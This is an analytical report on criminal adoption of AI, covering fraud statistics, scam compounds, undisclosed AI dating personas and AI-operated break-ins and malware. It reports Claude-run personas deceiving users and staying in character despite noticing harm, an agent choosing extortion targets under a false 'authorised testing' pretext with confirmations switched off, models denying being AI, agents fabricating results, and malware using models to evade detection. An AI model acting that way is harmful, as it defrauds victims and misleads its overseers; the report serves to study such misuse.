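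Even the speed at which criminals adopt new technologies is open to question. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) cites ransom payments in Bitcoin as an example of how quickly they do so. Ransomware gangs began to demand bitcoins on a large scale with CryptoLocker in September 2013, more than four years after the currency started. Before then, many of them took payment in prepaid cash vouchers.

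Encrypted phones followed a similar course. Companies were already using encrypted email on BlackBerry phones in the early 2000s. From about 2008, a Canadian firm, Phantom Secure, sold modified BlackBerrys that became popular with drug traffickers. EncroChat, which entered the same trade in the mid-2010s, charged about £3,000 a year per phone and had some 60,000 users when French and Dutch police broke into its network in 2020. Hughes and colleagues consider such services a case of adaptation. Independent specialists redesigned existing systems and sold them to criminals, while the established gangs were only customers.

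WhatsApp finished encrypting the messages of its billion users in April 2016. Criminals had spent years paying high prices for encryption that everybody else then got free. But WhatsApp's encryption came from software that privacy activists had developed, and public worry about government surveillance had grown sharply after 2013. Sales of encrypted phones to criminals would have been a poor way to predict either the activists' software or the public's worry.

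### A cloned voice that nobody can check

The best-known early crime attributed to a cloned voice took place in March 2019. According to the victim's insurer, the head of a British energy company took a call from someone who sounded like his boss at the German parent company. He sent €220,000 (about $243,000 at the time) to an account in Hungary. The insurer believed the caller had used AI to imitate the boss. However, nobody has published a recording or a forensic analysis, so the caller may have been a good mimic.

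People who retell the story tend to leave out the doubt. *The security threat of AI-enabled cyberattacks* (2022), a report from Traficom, the Finnish transport and communications agency, presents the case as fact. It also moves the call to July and makes the British executive the person imitated instead of the victim. It describes another case, from 2020, in which fraudsters cloned a director's voice to order transfers of $35 million from Hong Kong. The report argues that such attacks certainly used AI because only recent AI made them possible. That reasoning is circular, since fraudsters were imitating executives by telephone long before computers could.

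Legitimate users cloned voices before criminals did, whether or not the disputed call counts. In 2010 a Scottish company used old recordings of the American film critic Roger Ebert, who had lost his voice to cancer, to build him a synthetic one. If the call is excluded, criminals followed even later.

The order is different for face-swapped video. Anonymous users were posting fake pornography of actresses by the end of 2017, while one of the first prominent legitimate uses was a malaria charity's film of April 2019, in which David Beckham appeared to speak nine languages. Unlike the charity, the abusers didn't need consent or a professional result, and most of them were hobbyists who made no money. Some people later turned it into a business. Hughes and colleagues found a forum advertisement from spring 2023 offering fake nude pictures of any woman for a dollar each.

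### The malware that took seven years

Security experts expected criminals to put machine learning inside malware long before criminals did so. In August 2018 IBM presented DeepLocker, malware its researchers had built as a demonstration, which used an AI model to stay hidden until it reached a chosen victim. Nobody had seen such a program in a real attack. The researchers thought criminals would eventually use one, since the components were publicly available, and wrote that they would not be surprised if this was already happening.

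More than four years later, in December 2022, Traficom found little evidence of attacks using AI, apart from those that imitated voices and faces. It suggested that attackers had little reason to change because ordinary methods still worked, and that few of them understood AI. It added that data for training a model to attack computer networks was scarce, and that the models were too large to hide easily inside malware. Traficom thought that malware able to plan its own attacks was more than five years away. But it warned that investigators rarely see an attacker's own computers, where any AI would probably be running.

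Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reports that Google first saw malware query a language model during a live operation in June 2025, nearly seven years after DeepLocker. APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, was using the malware against targets in Ukraine. In the same month, Google found another program whose file names suggested a link to financially motivated criminals, but it was unfinished and could not yet break into anything. Google also lists a password-stealing program that used AI in real attacks in 2025, without saying who was behind it. Criminals may therefore have followed APT28 within months. Google's next report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), describes the benefits to attackers at the end of 2025 mainly as productivity gains.

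This order fits Traficom's forecast that states would use AI in attacks first and that the methods would then spread to attackers with less money and skill, but it does not fit the saying about early adopters well. Defenders had adopted AI well before attackers. Traficom dates its use in security products to at least 2007, and Brundage and colleagues described it as widespread by 2018. Anyone relying on malware as an indicator in those years would have missed the spread of machine learning through the security industry.

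Ordinary criminals don't adopt every attack that researchers develop. In 2014, researchers described Rowhammer, a way to corrupt a computer's memory by repeatedly reading neighbouring parts of it. Hughes and colleagues cite it as a complex attack that is still largely absent from real cybercrime, and argue that what experienced researchers can do in a well-funded laboratory is a poor guide to what makes money for criminals.

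### Two forecasts of AI crime

The forecast by Brundage and colleagues, published in February 2018, covered technologies that were available or plausible within five years. They called their scenarios illustrations, not definitive predictions, so marking each one right or wrong would be unfair. But they expected real attacks using machine learning "soon", if none had happened already. They also cited a survey at Black Hat, a large security conference, in which 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within twelve months.

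Traficom's report appeared two months before the five years were up, so it is a convenient check on the 2018 scenarios. By then, impersonation was the only well-established criminal use of AI, and the evidence for it was a handful of cases. Nothing had happened like the 2018 scenario in which organised crime groups in eastern Europe adopt an AI method for finding software flaws "after a year or two" and extort €300 each from tens of millions of people.

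Much of what they described later came true. They expected chatbots that could win a victim's trust in a long conversation, and perhaps eventually pass for another person on a video call. In early 2024 an employee in Hong Kong paid about $25 million after a video meeting with imitations of his colleagues. They also expected AI to let scammers tailor each message to its recipient without sending fewer messages. By 2025 almost every notable AI tool that Google Threat Intelligence Group saw advertised on underground forums was marketed for phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money.

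Tailored messages show how long the delay could be. In 2016, researchers at the security company ZeroFox demonstrated a program that wrote personalised tweets to lure people into clicking on a link. According to Traficom, it worked four times faster than a human and got more clicks. Criminals made little use of the idea until capable chatbots became available to everyone at the end of 2022. By then, advertisers had been profiling people and choosing messages to suit them for years. Brundage and colleagues correctly predicted how AI would help criminals, but expected them to adopt it sooner than they did.

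The other forecast came from a workshop at University College London in February 2019, which published its results in 2020. Its 31 participants, from universities, companies, police and government, looked up to 15 years ahead. They rated possible crimes for harm (H), criminal profit (P), how achievable each was (A) and how difficult it would be to defeat (D). The organisers then gave each crime the score

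min(A + D, H + P),

so that a crime had to be both likely to succeed and damaging to rank highly.

Fake audio and video of real people ranked first, which looks like a very good prediction. Tailored phishing was also among the six crimes of greatest concern, and it became common within about four years. The six also included the use of driverless vehicles as terrorist weapons, but no such attack was publicly known by the end of 2025. Disruption of AI-controlled systems was also in the group. Through 2025, Hughes and colleagues found forum members discussing news reports of such attacks, but no sign that they were carrying them out.

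The workshop's worst misjudgement was probably about the forgery of art and music. Participants rated it the least worrying crime, partly because AI was still so bad at it. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a man with collecting more than $10 million in royalties by having automated accounts play hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs. The workshop also had no category for fake sexual images of private individuals, although face-swapped pornography had been circulating for more than a year. Participants generally worried more about crimes that could affect whole societies than about harm to single victims.

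Half of the workshop's fifteen years are still to come, so driverless attacks may yet happen. But the ratings can't show whether criminals lead, because they measure how bad a crime would be, not when it would start. Neither forecast gave dates for the corresponding legitimate use. The two forecasts' record suggests that a convincing demonstration may come five years or more before criminals make much use of the method.

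### Where criminals did lead

Concealment was the main early attraction of both Bitcoin and encrypted phones. Foley and colleagues point out that cash is anonymous but has to change hands physically, while a card payment works at a distance but leaves a trail. Bitcoin seemed to offer both anonymity and payment at a distance. In 2011 an honest customer had no need for it, because bank cards were faster and easier to use, but a drug dealer who wanted to sell by post had no other option nearly as good.

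The lack of a good substitute explains more of the cases in the table than the need for concealment alone. A company that needed computing power in 2004 could buy servers, but a spammer could not run a large operation for long from servers in his own name. A botnet gave him free machines and let him hide behind other people's addresses. Film studios already had expensive ways to replace an actor's face, while the people who made abusive videos did not. In all these cases, legitimate users could wait for a better product.

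Email, drones and machine learning were different, because honest users had as much to gain from them as criminals did, and usually more money to spend. AI agents mostly belong with this group. They appeal mainly because they save labour, which insurers and retailers want as much as fraud gangs do. Brundage and colleagues argue that AI can also give attackers more anonymity, since a system that acts alone lets its user stay away from the scene. But AI companies can keep records of what their customers' agents do, so the closest parallel to Bitcoin would be an agent built on an open-weight model and running on the criminal's own machines. Honest firms that are content with a hosted service would have little reason to adopt such an agent early, so criminals could plausibly be its first large group of users.

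## What do police reports and fraud research show about automated scams?

The economic arguments that criminals will adopt autonomous agents before legitimate users do are strongest for fraud, because a scammer loses almost nothing when an agent botches a call. Police forces and international bodies now publish a great deal about AI and fraud, but most of it covers whether criminals use AI, not how much autonomy they give it.

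### Official warnings about autonomous crime

In March 2025 Europol, the EU's police agency, warned in *EU-SOCTA 2025*, its assessment of organised crime, that fully autonomous AI "could pave the way for entirely AI-controlled criminal networks", as quoted by Agence Europe. Europol raised this only as a possibility. Infosecurity Magazine's *Europol Warns of “Shadow Alliance” Between States and Criminals* also lists more immediate uses that Europol had in mind, such as sorting stolen information and automating ransom negotiations.

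Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) calls agentic AI "a developing driver for crime" and contrasts it with generative AI, which gangs already use to write computer code and call-centre scripts. The nearest thing to autonomy in its fraud chapter is the voice chatbot, which gangs increasingly use to screen potential victims "at industrial volume" before passing the promising ones to human operators. At that volume, the bots presumably talk to people unsupervised. This is real delegation, but the task is short and a mistake loses the gang only one potential victim.

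In the report's final chapter, "Looking ahead", Europol goes much further. It writes that cybercriminals "have already begun" to use agentic systems capable of carrying out entire criminal workflows with little or no human involvement, but it gives no example. The wording is also ambiguous, because a gang can use a system capable of running a whole fraud and still approve every step. If Europol meant that gangs already leave whole frauds to agents, the claim is hard to reconcile with the report's own chapter on fraud, which deserves more weight because it names specific uses.

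The report is also a poor source for identifying a trend. Europol drew mainly on intelligence from major investigations it supported in 2025, and describes its data as primarily qualitative. *IOCTA 2026* (Riehle, 2026) dates the report's publication to 28 April 2026, when the events it covers were four to sixteen months old. A later summary of Europol's *The blueprint of criminal opportunism* mentions that criminal networks use AI to expand their operations and reduce their risks, but this again concerns AI use in general.

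The United Nations has studied the scam industry of Southeast Asia, where criminal syndicates run frauds from guarded compounds. According to the reporter Poppy McPherson, UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office, estimated 2025 scam losses at $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion across East Asia, Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand. OCCRP's *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy* reports that UNODC documented generative AI, deepfakes and "automated fraud". UN News (2026) mentions deepfakes and voice cloning. None of these terms specifies how autonomously the software acts. A person may be speaking through a cloned voice, and a program that sends a million identical text messages is automated but is not an agent.

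INTERPOL's fraud assessment of March 2026, which BioCatch cited, concerns what agents can do. INTERPOL's police operations provide firmer numbers. UNICRI's *Crime Justice Trends Quarterly* (2026) lists an operation against online scams in Africa, with 651 arrests and $4.3 million recovered, and another in the Middle East and North Africa, with 201 arrests. But arrests are a bad measure of automation. If a gang replaced fifty callers with agents, the police would have fifty fewer people to arrest, and the statistics might seem to show a decline in fraud.

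In May 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises the country on computer security, judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyberattacks unlikely before 2027. That forecast concerns break-ins, so it leaves open whether a simple scam could run without a person. The National Crime Agency, which leads the fight against organised crime, has warned that AI makes scams more convincing and easier to run on a large scale. AI can do both even when a person still sends every message.

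### What victims can report

The best-known numbers come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports from the public. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 22,364 AI-related complaints out of 1,008,597, or 2.2%. These complaints account for $893 million of the $20.9 billion in reported losses, or 4.3%. Both shares vary a lot by type of fraud.

| Type of fraud | AI-related share of complaints | AI-related share of losses |
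|---|---|---|
| Investment | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| Employment | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Technical or customer support | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Business email compromise | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| All complaints | 2.2% | 4.3% |

In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as an executive or supplier to trick someone into transferring money. The best-known stories about cloned voices involve this crime, yet it has one of the lowest shares in the table.

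The average loss is about $39,900 in AI-related complaints and $20,700 in all complaints. About two-thirds of this gap comes from the mix of crimes, so these averages are not evidence that AI makes scams twice as lucrative. Investment frauds, with an average loss of $118,500, make up 19% of AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints. Within investment fraud, the average AI-related loss is just 22% above the category's average.

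The label is loose because the FBI applies it when a complaint contains a reference to AI. A complaint about a fake company that promised profits from an "AI trading robot" would qualify even if the fraudsters had never used AI. SecureWorld's *FBI* calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling", because victims often fail to recognise AI. The FBI agrees that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. The true figure is probably much higher, but the $893 million is not strictly a floor because it can include frauds that didn't involve AI. The FBI's comparison with 2023 and 2024 shows no AI figures for those years, so there is no trend to examine.

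If victims were better at recognizing AI, their reports would help measure how often scammers use it, but not how autonomously it acts. Suppose three people receive the same affectionate message. A worker copied the first from a chatbot, an agent drafted the second for a worker to approve, and an agent sent the third with no human involved. The victims would file identical complaints. Only someone in the scam operation, or the company that supplied the AI, can distinguish these cases.

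### What workers in the compounds say

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders of romance-baiting scams between 2022 and 2025 for *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. In these scams, a scammer spends weeks building a friendship or romance by text, then steers the victim towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly survivors of human trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

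The researchers also mapped a division of about 300 people in Myanmar, using floor plans sketched by trafficking victims and figures confirmed by personnel staff. About 87% of the division's staff found people to scam and gained their trust. The other 13% took the money, laundered it, managed the operation or ran its technology. In the paper's summary, the researchers apply the 87% figure to scam labour in general, which is a large generalization from one division.

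From late 2024 the researchers asked specifically about AI, and all 34 insiders they interviewed reported using ChatGPT daily. Workers used it to polish their English and translate messages, and pasted in a victim's chat history to get a suggested reply. They copied the results into the conversation by hand. This is the lowest level on Feng and colleagues' scale of autonomy, where the worker is an operator.

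These interviews give some idea of how much AI use the FBI's figures leave out. The FBI says that organised groups in Southeast Asia using forced labour commit most cryptocurrency investment scams, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025. If ChatGPT is as common in the compounds as the 34 interviews indicate, most of these frauds involved AI, yet only 6% of investment complaints mention it.

More advanced uses were rarer. Fewer than 35% of the 34 insiders described pilots in which AI wrote varied opening messages or helped one worker chat with several victims at once. Gressel and colleagues heard reports of gangs automating first contact, and saw early trust-building become more automated over the year. They heard of no gang that had automated all of trust-building or an entire scam.

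However, the study could have missed a gang that runs fully automated scams. The researchers found interviewees through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, and a scam without workers leaves no survivors to interview. The study is therefore good evidence of how compounds use AI, but weak evidence that fully automated scams don't exist elsewhere.

### A long scam, stage by stage

A romance-baiting scam has five stages, which differ greatly in how much a mistake costs.

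| Stage | Typical work | Known to run without people? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding victims | Placing advertisements, creating fake accounts, sending mass messages | Largely, with ordinary software |
| First contact | Opening a conversation, asking about job, family and savings | Yes, in some operations |
| Building trust | Weeks or months of daily messages | Yes, on one network of dating apps; in compounds, only partly |
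| Payment | Persuading the victim to invest, then to invest more | Only for small purchases inside an app |
| Laundering | Moving the money and turning it into cash | Some transfers, with ordinary software |

Criminals could find victims on a huge scale before they had AI agents. Europol describes a group of seven people, arrested in October 2025, who rented out equipment holding 40,000 SIM cards. Their customers used it to create more than 49 million online accounts. Fraudsters also pay for advertisements on large platforms, whose systems choose who sees them. A forecaster could easily mistake this kind of automation for autonomy, although a program that registers accounts only follows fixed rules.

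AI agents are well suited to making first contact with potential victims. In the scam compounds, workers ask new contacts a set list of questions and drop those who are poor, sceptical or slow to answer. The voice bots Europol describes seem to do the same job by telephone. Most contacts never yield any money anyway, so a bot that wrongly drops a few good prospects hardly affects the gang's income.

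In all 145 interviews, insiders described handing the victim over to senior specialists at the payment stage. The specialists respond to doubts as they arise and manage the fake investment site, which shows invented profits and may allow a small withdrawal to gain the victim's confidence. Gressel and colleagues expect people to keep this job even if agents take over the earlier stages, because an error could waste the weeks of work already put into the victim.

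Laundering is partly automated, but again mostly without AI. Europol describes blockchain services that mix or exchange funds under fixed rules, at any hour and without a middleman. Turning the proceeds into cash often still requires a person, for example at a cryptocurrency exchange desk. Some frauds also need a courier to collect gold or other valuables at the victim's door. The FBI received about 725 complaints about such couriers in 2025, with losses of $311.8 million, or roughly $430,000 per complaint.

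This pattern fits the earlier calculation of the success rates that different crimes require. Gangs delegate frequent steps to AI when a failure would lose them little, and keep people for the steps where a failure would lose them a lot. No police report or study discussed here documents an agent moving a gang's own money unsupervised.

### The dating apps with 4,700 AI personas

The clearest case of AI building trust unattended comes from the records of Anthropic, an AI company. Its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps, mainly for American users. The studio advertised its service as fully human, but in two weeks of April 2026 Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas, run by its Claude models, in conversation with at least 25,000 people.

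The personas sent about 2.36 million messages in that time, or at most 94 per person. If a human worker could send one message a minute for twelve hours a day, the studio would have needed around 230 people working every day to match that output. The division in Myanmar had about 260 people doing the same kind of work.

According to Anthropic, the personas ran autonomously. They followed a fixed sequence of conversation stages, deflected requests for photos or video calls, and never disclosed that they were automated. The studio therefore delegated a great deal to them, but only within a narrow task. Anthropic does not describe anyone approving individual messages, and doing so would have been hard at 170,000 messages a day.

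About a quarter of the studio's profiles belonged to real gig workers, who made live video calls and followed users on social media to persuade them that the apps were genuine. For written messages, a smaller AI model from another company suggested three replies, and the worker tapped one. The studio therefore ran agents at two very different levels of autonomy.

The studio could take this approach because each mistake put little money at risk. Users paid for more messages and matches with coins they bought in the app, so if a persona said something absurd, the studio lost one customer's small purchases. In romance-baiting, the same blunder could cost a gang a six-figure sum. The dating apps therefore show that a profit-seeking group will leave trust-building to AI when each relationship is worth little, but not that a compound would trust an agent with its richest victims.

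Deceptive dating bots are also older than modern AI. Internal data leaked by hackers in 2015 showed that Ashley Madison, a dating site for married people, had tens of thousands of automated female profiles that sent stock phrases to get men to pay. By 2026, the conversations were better and longer, but the business model was the same and the bots still sent messages without human approval. A forecaster who measured autonomy only by counting unattended messages would have concluded that it was high a decade too early.

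Anthropic warns that the cases in its report are notable rather than typical. It compares the studio with a 2025 case in which someone offered other scammers a Telegram bot that generated messages for dating apps. Two cases reported by one company cannot show how common either arrangement is.

### An experiment on trust

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an agent could build trust itself. They recruited 36 volunteers, mostly through a university, and 22 remained after a pilot and some withdrawals. Each participant chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. The participants believed both partners were human.

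One partner was a person with six hours of training in the scammers' methods. The other was an agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Separate parts of the agent wrote replies, summarised earlier days and decided whether to restart a conversation that had gone quiet. Both partners followed a seven-day plan drawn from real scam manuals, but the researchers kept the chats platonic and watched for signs of distress.

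At the end, participants filled in questionnaires on how much they trusted each partner. The agent scored higher overall (p = 0.007; if people trusted both equally, a difference this large would arise by chance in fewer than one experiment in a hundred). Participants had also sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. One described it as a very good listener. Several had briefly suspected that it was an AI, but nearly all of them accepted its excuses.

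On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. About ten people (46%) agreed when the agent asked, and about four (18%) agreed when the human asked. The strength of this result depends on how many people agreed both times. If all four who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the agent's, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. If nobody agreed both times, it would arise by chance about 18% of the time.

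The two requests also differed. The human recommended a puzzle app and the agent a productivity app, each with its own pretext, so some people may have just preferred the productivity app. The human partners were novices, whereas compound workers have months of practice and may face violence if they fail. The researchers required participants to keep talking, so they could not test whether an agent would keep a stranger interested in the first hours, when contact is easily lost. Nobody risked any money, and Gressel and colleagues do not treat the 46% as a forecast of financial losses.

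The experiment still shows that by August 2025, when the researchers reported their findings to the AI companies, an agent could keep up a false identity for a week and win at least as much trust as a briefly trained person. The studio behind the dating apps was delegating a similar task to AI on a large scale by April 2026. The actual gap could be shorter, since the studio may have started well before Anthropic's two-week window.

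AI suppliers would find this misuse hard to notice. Gressel and colleagues gave three leading models the same false persona and asked each model five questions about whether it was an AI, repeating each question 20 times. None of the 300 answers disclosed that the model was an AI. The researchers also ran three companies' content filters on 250 artificial dialogues from romance-baiting scams, in which most early messages are simply kind. One filter flagged 18.8% of the dialogues, but always for the wrong reason, such as mistaking a friendly joke for harassment.

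Anthropic had the same difficulty with the dating apps. The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companionship service, and no single exchange revealed the deception or the payments. In a few sampled cases, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. When suppliers rarely notice a scam, their safeguards and records do less to deter criminals.

### Do AI tools make scams more profitable?

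Blockchain records provide another way to study AI in fraud. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, can sometimes see that a scam's digital wallets have paid sellers of AI tools, such as face-swapping software. In January 2026 it reported that scams with such links took in an average of $3.2 million each, about 4.5 times the $719,000 average for those without.

This is a correlation, and there are good reasons to doubt that AI caused the whole difference. A large gang can afford more tools of every kind, so its size may explain both the purchases and the income. A large gang also leaves more transactions to trace, so Chainalysis is more likely to find a payment to an AI seller. Small scams that use a free chatbot would be counted in the group without links to AI sellers.

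This effect could be strong even if AI made no difference to anyone's income. Suppose 100 large scams earn $4 million each and 900 small ones earn $500,000 each. If 60 of the large scams and 20 of the small ones have a visible link to an AI seller, the linked scams earn about $3.1 million on average and the others about $652,000, a ratio of nearly five to one.

Researchers could estimate the true effect by following the same scams before and after their operators' first purchase and comparing them with similar scams whose operators bought nothing. Even then, they could not tell from a payment for face-swapping software whether a person was behind the false face. According to Gressel and colleagues, workers in the compounds routinely use such software in brief video calls to reassure doubtful victims.

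### Forced labour and the incentive to automate

The insiders named cost as the main obstacle to replacing people in the compounds with agents, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying an AI company for each message. The compounds might otherwise be the first to make the switch, since most of their work is text and much of it follows a script.

A rough calculation shows how this could be true. Suppose a compound spends $300 a month on holding a worker who keeps 50 conversations going, or $6 per conversation. At 200 messages per conversation each month, about the rate on the dating apps, an agent would have to cost less than 3 cents per message to be cheaper. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens (word fragments) of input, so a reply for which it reread 10,000 tokens of instructions and earlier messages would cost about 3 cents. The worker's cost and workload are invented,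 but if the real figures are close, a modest fall in the price of AI would make the agent cheaper than the worker.

Compounds also profit from coerced workers in ways they could not profit from an AI agent. They charge workers inflated prices for basic amenities to keep them in debt, and one insider was billed for "breathing seaside air". The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports victims' accounts of being sold from one compound to another. A boss who replaced these workers with software would lose the money they owed and whatever they might be sold for.

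The dating studio, by contrast, paid its gig workers for each message, video call and social media follow, and it gave most of the conversation to AI. The two businesses differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only weak evidence that forced labour delays automation. If it does, some of the world's largest fraud organisations may be among the last to let AI agents work alone.

Scam operators also have reasons to replace workers with AI agents. Agents can chat in many languages, don't escape and can't testify. They also don't need dormitories, which police can easily find. Gressel and colleagues think that as raids make coerced labour less viable, running scams remotely with AI may become the only way to sustain them on a large scale. They consider full automation inevitable, but expect people to keep handling the payment stage.

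So far, no published figures show that AI agents have reduced the workforce in scam compounds. In 2025 UNODC wrote of hundreds of thousands of trafficked victims and willing participants. In July 2026 Fortune (2026) reported hundreds of compounds across Southeast Asia, and NDTV's *Cybercrime Gangs Extorted Over $88 Billion In Scams From Asia-Pacific* reported that people from at least 80 countries and territories had been found in them. None of these figures is a regular headcount that would reveal a gradual change.

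A fall in staff numbers would be hard to interpret in any case. After Myanmar's army raided KK Park, a large compound near the Thai border, in October 2025, more than a thousand people fled to Thailand. Counts taken before and after the raid would have shown a sharp drop in staff that had nothing to do with AI. Even if the bosses then replaced the missing workers with agents, they would have done so because of the raid. An insurer who took the change as a sign that agents had become more reliable would have been mistaken.

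## How independently have AI agents carried out break-ins and malware attacks?

A break-in usually leaves better evidence of an agent's autonomy than a scam does, because the victim or the AI company often has timestamped records of the intruder's commands. Investigators can use the timing to estimate which steps a person took and which an agent took alone.

They also have to separate attacks that an AI carries out from attacks that it only helped to prepare. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, an investigation for the security company Bitdefender, Baciu calls an attack "AI-generated" if a model wrote the malware and "AI-assisted" if human engineers built the tools and used AI to work faster. In an "AI-operated" attack, the AI chooses the commands, reads the results and adjusts. Only this last label describes how an attack runs, because a criminal can have a model write a whole piece of malware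 and still make every decision in the attack himself.

### An extortion campaign in the summer of 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes an early AI-operated crime. A criminal tracked as GTG-2002 used Claude Code to break into organisations, steal their data and threaten to publish it. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Most ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000. Anthropic does not report that anyone paid, and no outside investigator has confirmed the account.

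The agent made decisions that one might expect a criminal to make himself. It worked out how to get into each network and which data to take. It studied the victim's finances to suggest a ransom, and wrote "profit plans" that compared blackmailing the organisation with selling the data or blackmailing the people named in it. The criminal supplied a file of standing instructions, in which he listed his preferred methods and claimed that the work was authorised security testing.

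In August, Anthropic wrote that this agent was making both strategic and tactical decisions. In November, comparing the case with a more autonomous one, it wrote that people had remained "very much in the loop". These descriptions can both be accurate, because an agent can propose a ransom that a person then approves. In a simulated session summary in the August report, the criminal switches off confirmation prompts, so the agent could probably run individual commands without approval while he still directed the campaign. On Feng and colleagues' scale, his role was between collaborator (level 2) and consultant (level 3).

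### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the more autonomous case, a spying operation, to a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

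The group built a framework around Claude Code that divided each attack into small tasks and gave them to several copies of the model. These agents mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People chose the targets and approved the main escalations, such as moving from reconnaissance to attack, using stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and deciding which data to take.

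In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, while the human worked for two to ten minutes. In another, the agent spent two to six hours extracting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and, in a shorter summary, that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. The spies therefore acted as approvers, which is level 4.

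### How much of the work was really the agent's?

Many security researchers were unconvinced by Anthropic's report. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes one of them, Daniel Card, calling it "a marketing stunt". Another, Kevin Beaumont, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as network addresses, that help other defenders recognise an attack. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* made the same complaint and rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value".

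The missing indicators made it hard for outsiders to confirm that the attacks had happened. But having them would not have settled how autonomous the agent was, because a network address doesn't show whether a person or the agent chose a command. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) reports a more relevant criticism, that the AI's actual role was unclear.

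Anthropic's main evidence is speed. At its peak, the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second, which Anthropic argues proves that the model was working autonomously. That speed rules out a person approving each request, but it is weaker evidence that the agent made good decisions, since an ordinary scanning program also sends many requests per second without making any decisions.

The 80–90% figure also depends on what counts as work. Anthropic applies it to "tactical" work in the full report but to "the campaign" in the summary, and doesn't explain whether the human share includes building the framework. As a hypothetical example, suppose engineers spent 200 hours on the framework, and each of 30 attacks then took ten hours of agent time and one hour of human time. People would account for 9% of the hours in the attacks but 43% of the hours in the whole operation. The human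 share would fall if the group reused the framework for more attacks, so even a large initial effort would not prevent highly autonomous attacks later.

CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports that both Anthropic and outside experts thought effective AI-driven attacks still required skilled people. One reason is that Claude sometimes made up results during the campaign. It reported obtaining passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery. Someone had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

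News coverage made the agent seem more effective than it was. The CyberScoop article opens by reporting breaches at at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had reported about 30 targets and only a handful of breaches. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) noted that experts had expected fully autonomous attacks in 12 to 18 months, and concluded that the timeline had just shrunk. But people authorised every major escalation in this campaign, so it did not prove those experts wrong.

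Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* found opinion split between alarm and scepticism. The critics were right that nobody outside Anthropic could check the percentage, but Anthropic's description of the approvals is specific and includes failures that make its own product look bad, so level 4 is still reasonable.

### Malware that consults a model

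Some malware contacts an AI model while running on a victim's device. Ordinary malware follows instructions its author wrote in advance. This newer kind can describe its situation to a model and act on the reply, so the author doesn't have to foresee every situation.

Google Threat Intelligence Group has described two malware programs that use Google's Gemini model. PROMPTFLUX, an unfinished program from June 2025 with a possible link to criminals, uses Gemini to rewrite its own code so that security software won't recognise it. PROMPTSPY runs on Android phones. It sends Gemini a description of the screen and receives instructions on where to tap, which helps it stay active on phones with different layouts.

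If such a program worked as intended, nobody would approve its steps, so its user would be an observer, at level 5. But the model makes the same small decision repeatedly, so PROMPTFLUX, like Feng and colleagues' calculator agent, is very autonomous at a narrow task. Ranking it above the Chinese espionage campaign would be misleading, because the agents in that campaign had far more to decide.

In May 2026 Google also reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes criminals built with AI. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw for which the software's maker has no fix yet. Finding such flaws used to take rare expertise, so the case is important evidence of AI's capability. It is poor evidence of autonomy, though, because the finished exploit could have come from an agent working alone for a week or from a person asking a chatbot for help at each step.

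### A year of banned accounts

These cases are exceptional because companies choose the most striking ones to publish. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a broader view by examining 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards or company investigators found them. These are not a random sample of all such accounts, because the researchers included an account only if they knew enough about its activity to match it to ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques.

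An account could use AI for several purposes:

| Purpose | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening a victim's defences | 54.9% |
| Moving from one machine to others in a network | 6.5% |

Most of these people used AI to prepare attacks or process what they stole. Only 54 accounts used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one compromised machine to others. This step requires many decisions about an unfamiliar network, so it would suit an autonomous agent. Yet 80% of the accounts had used Claude Code, which is an agent, so access to an agent evidently did not always lead people to have it carry out the attack.

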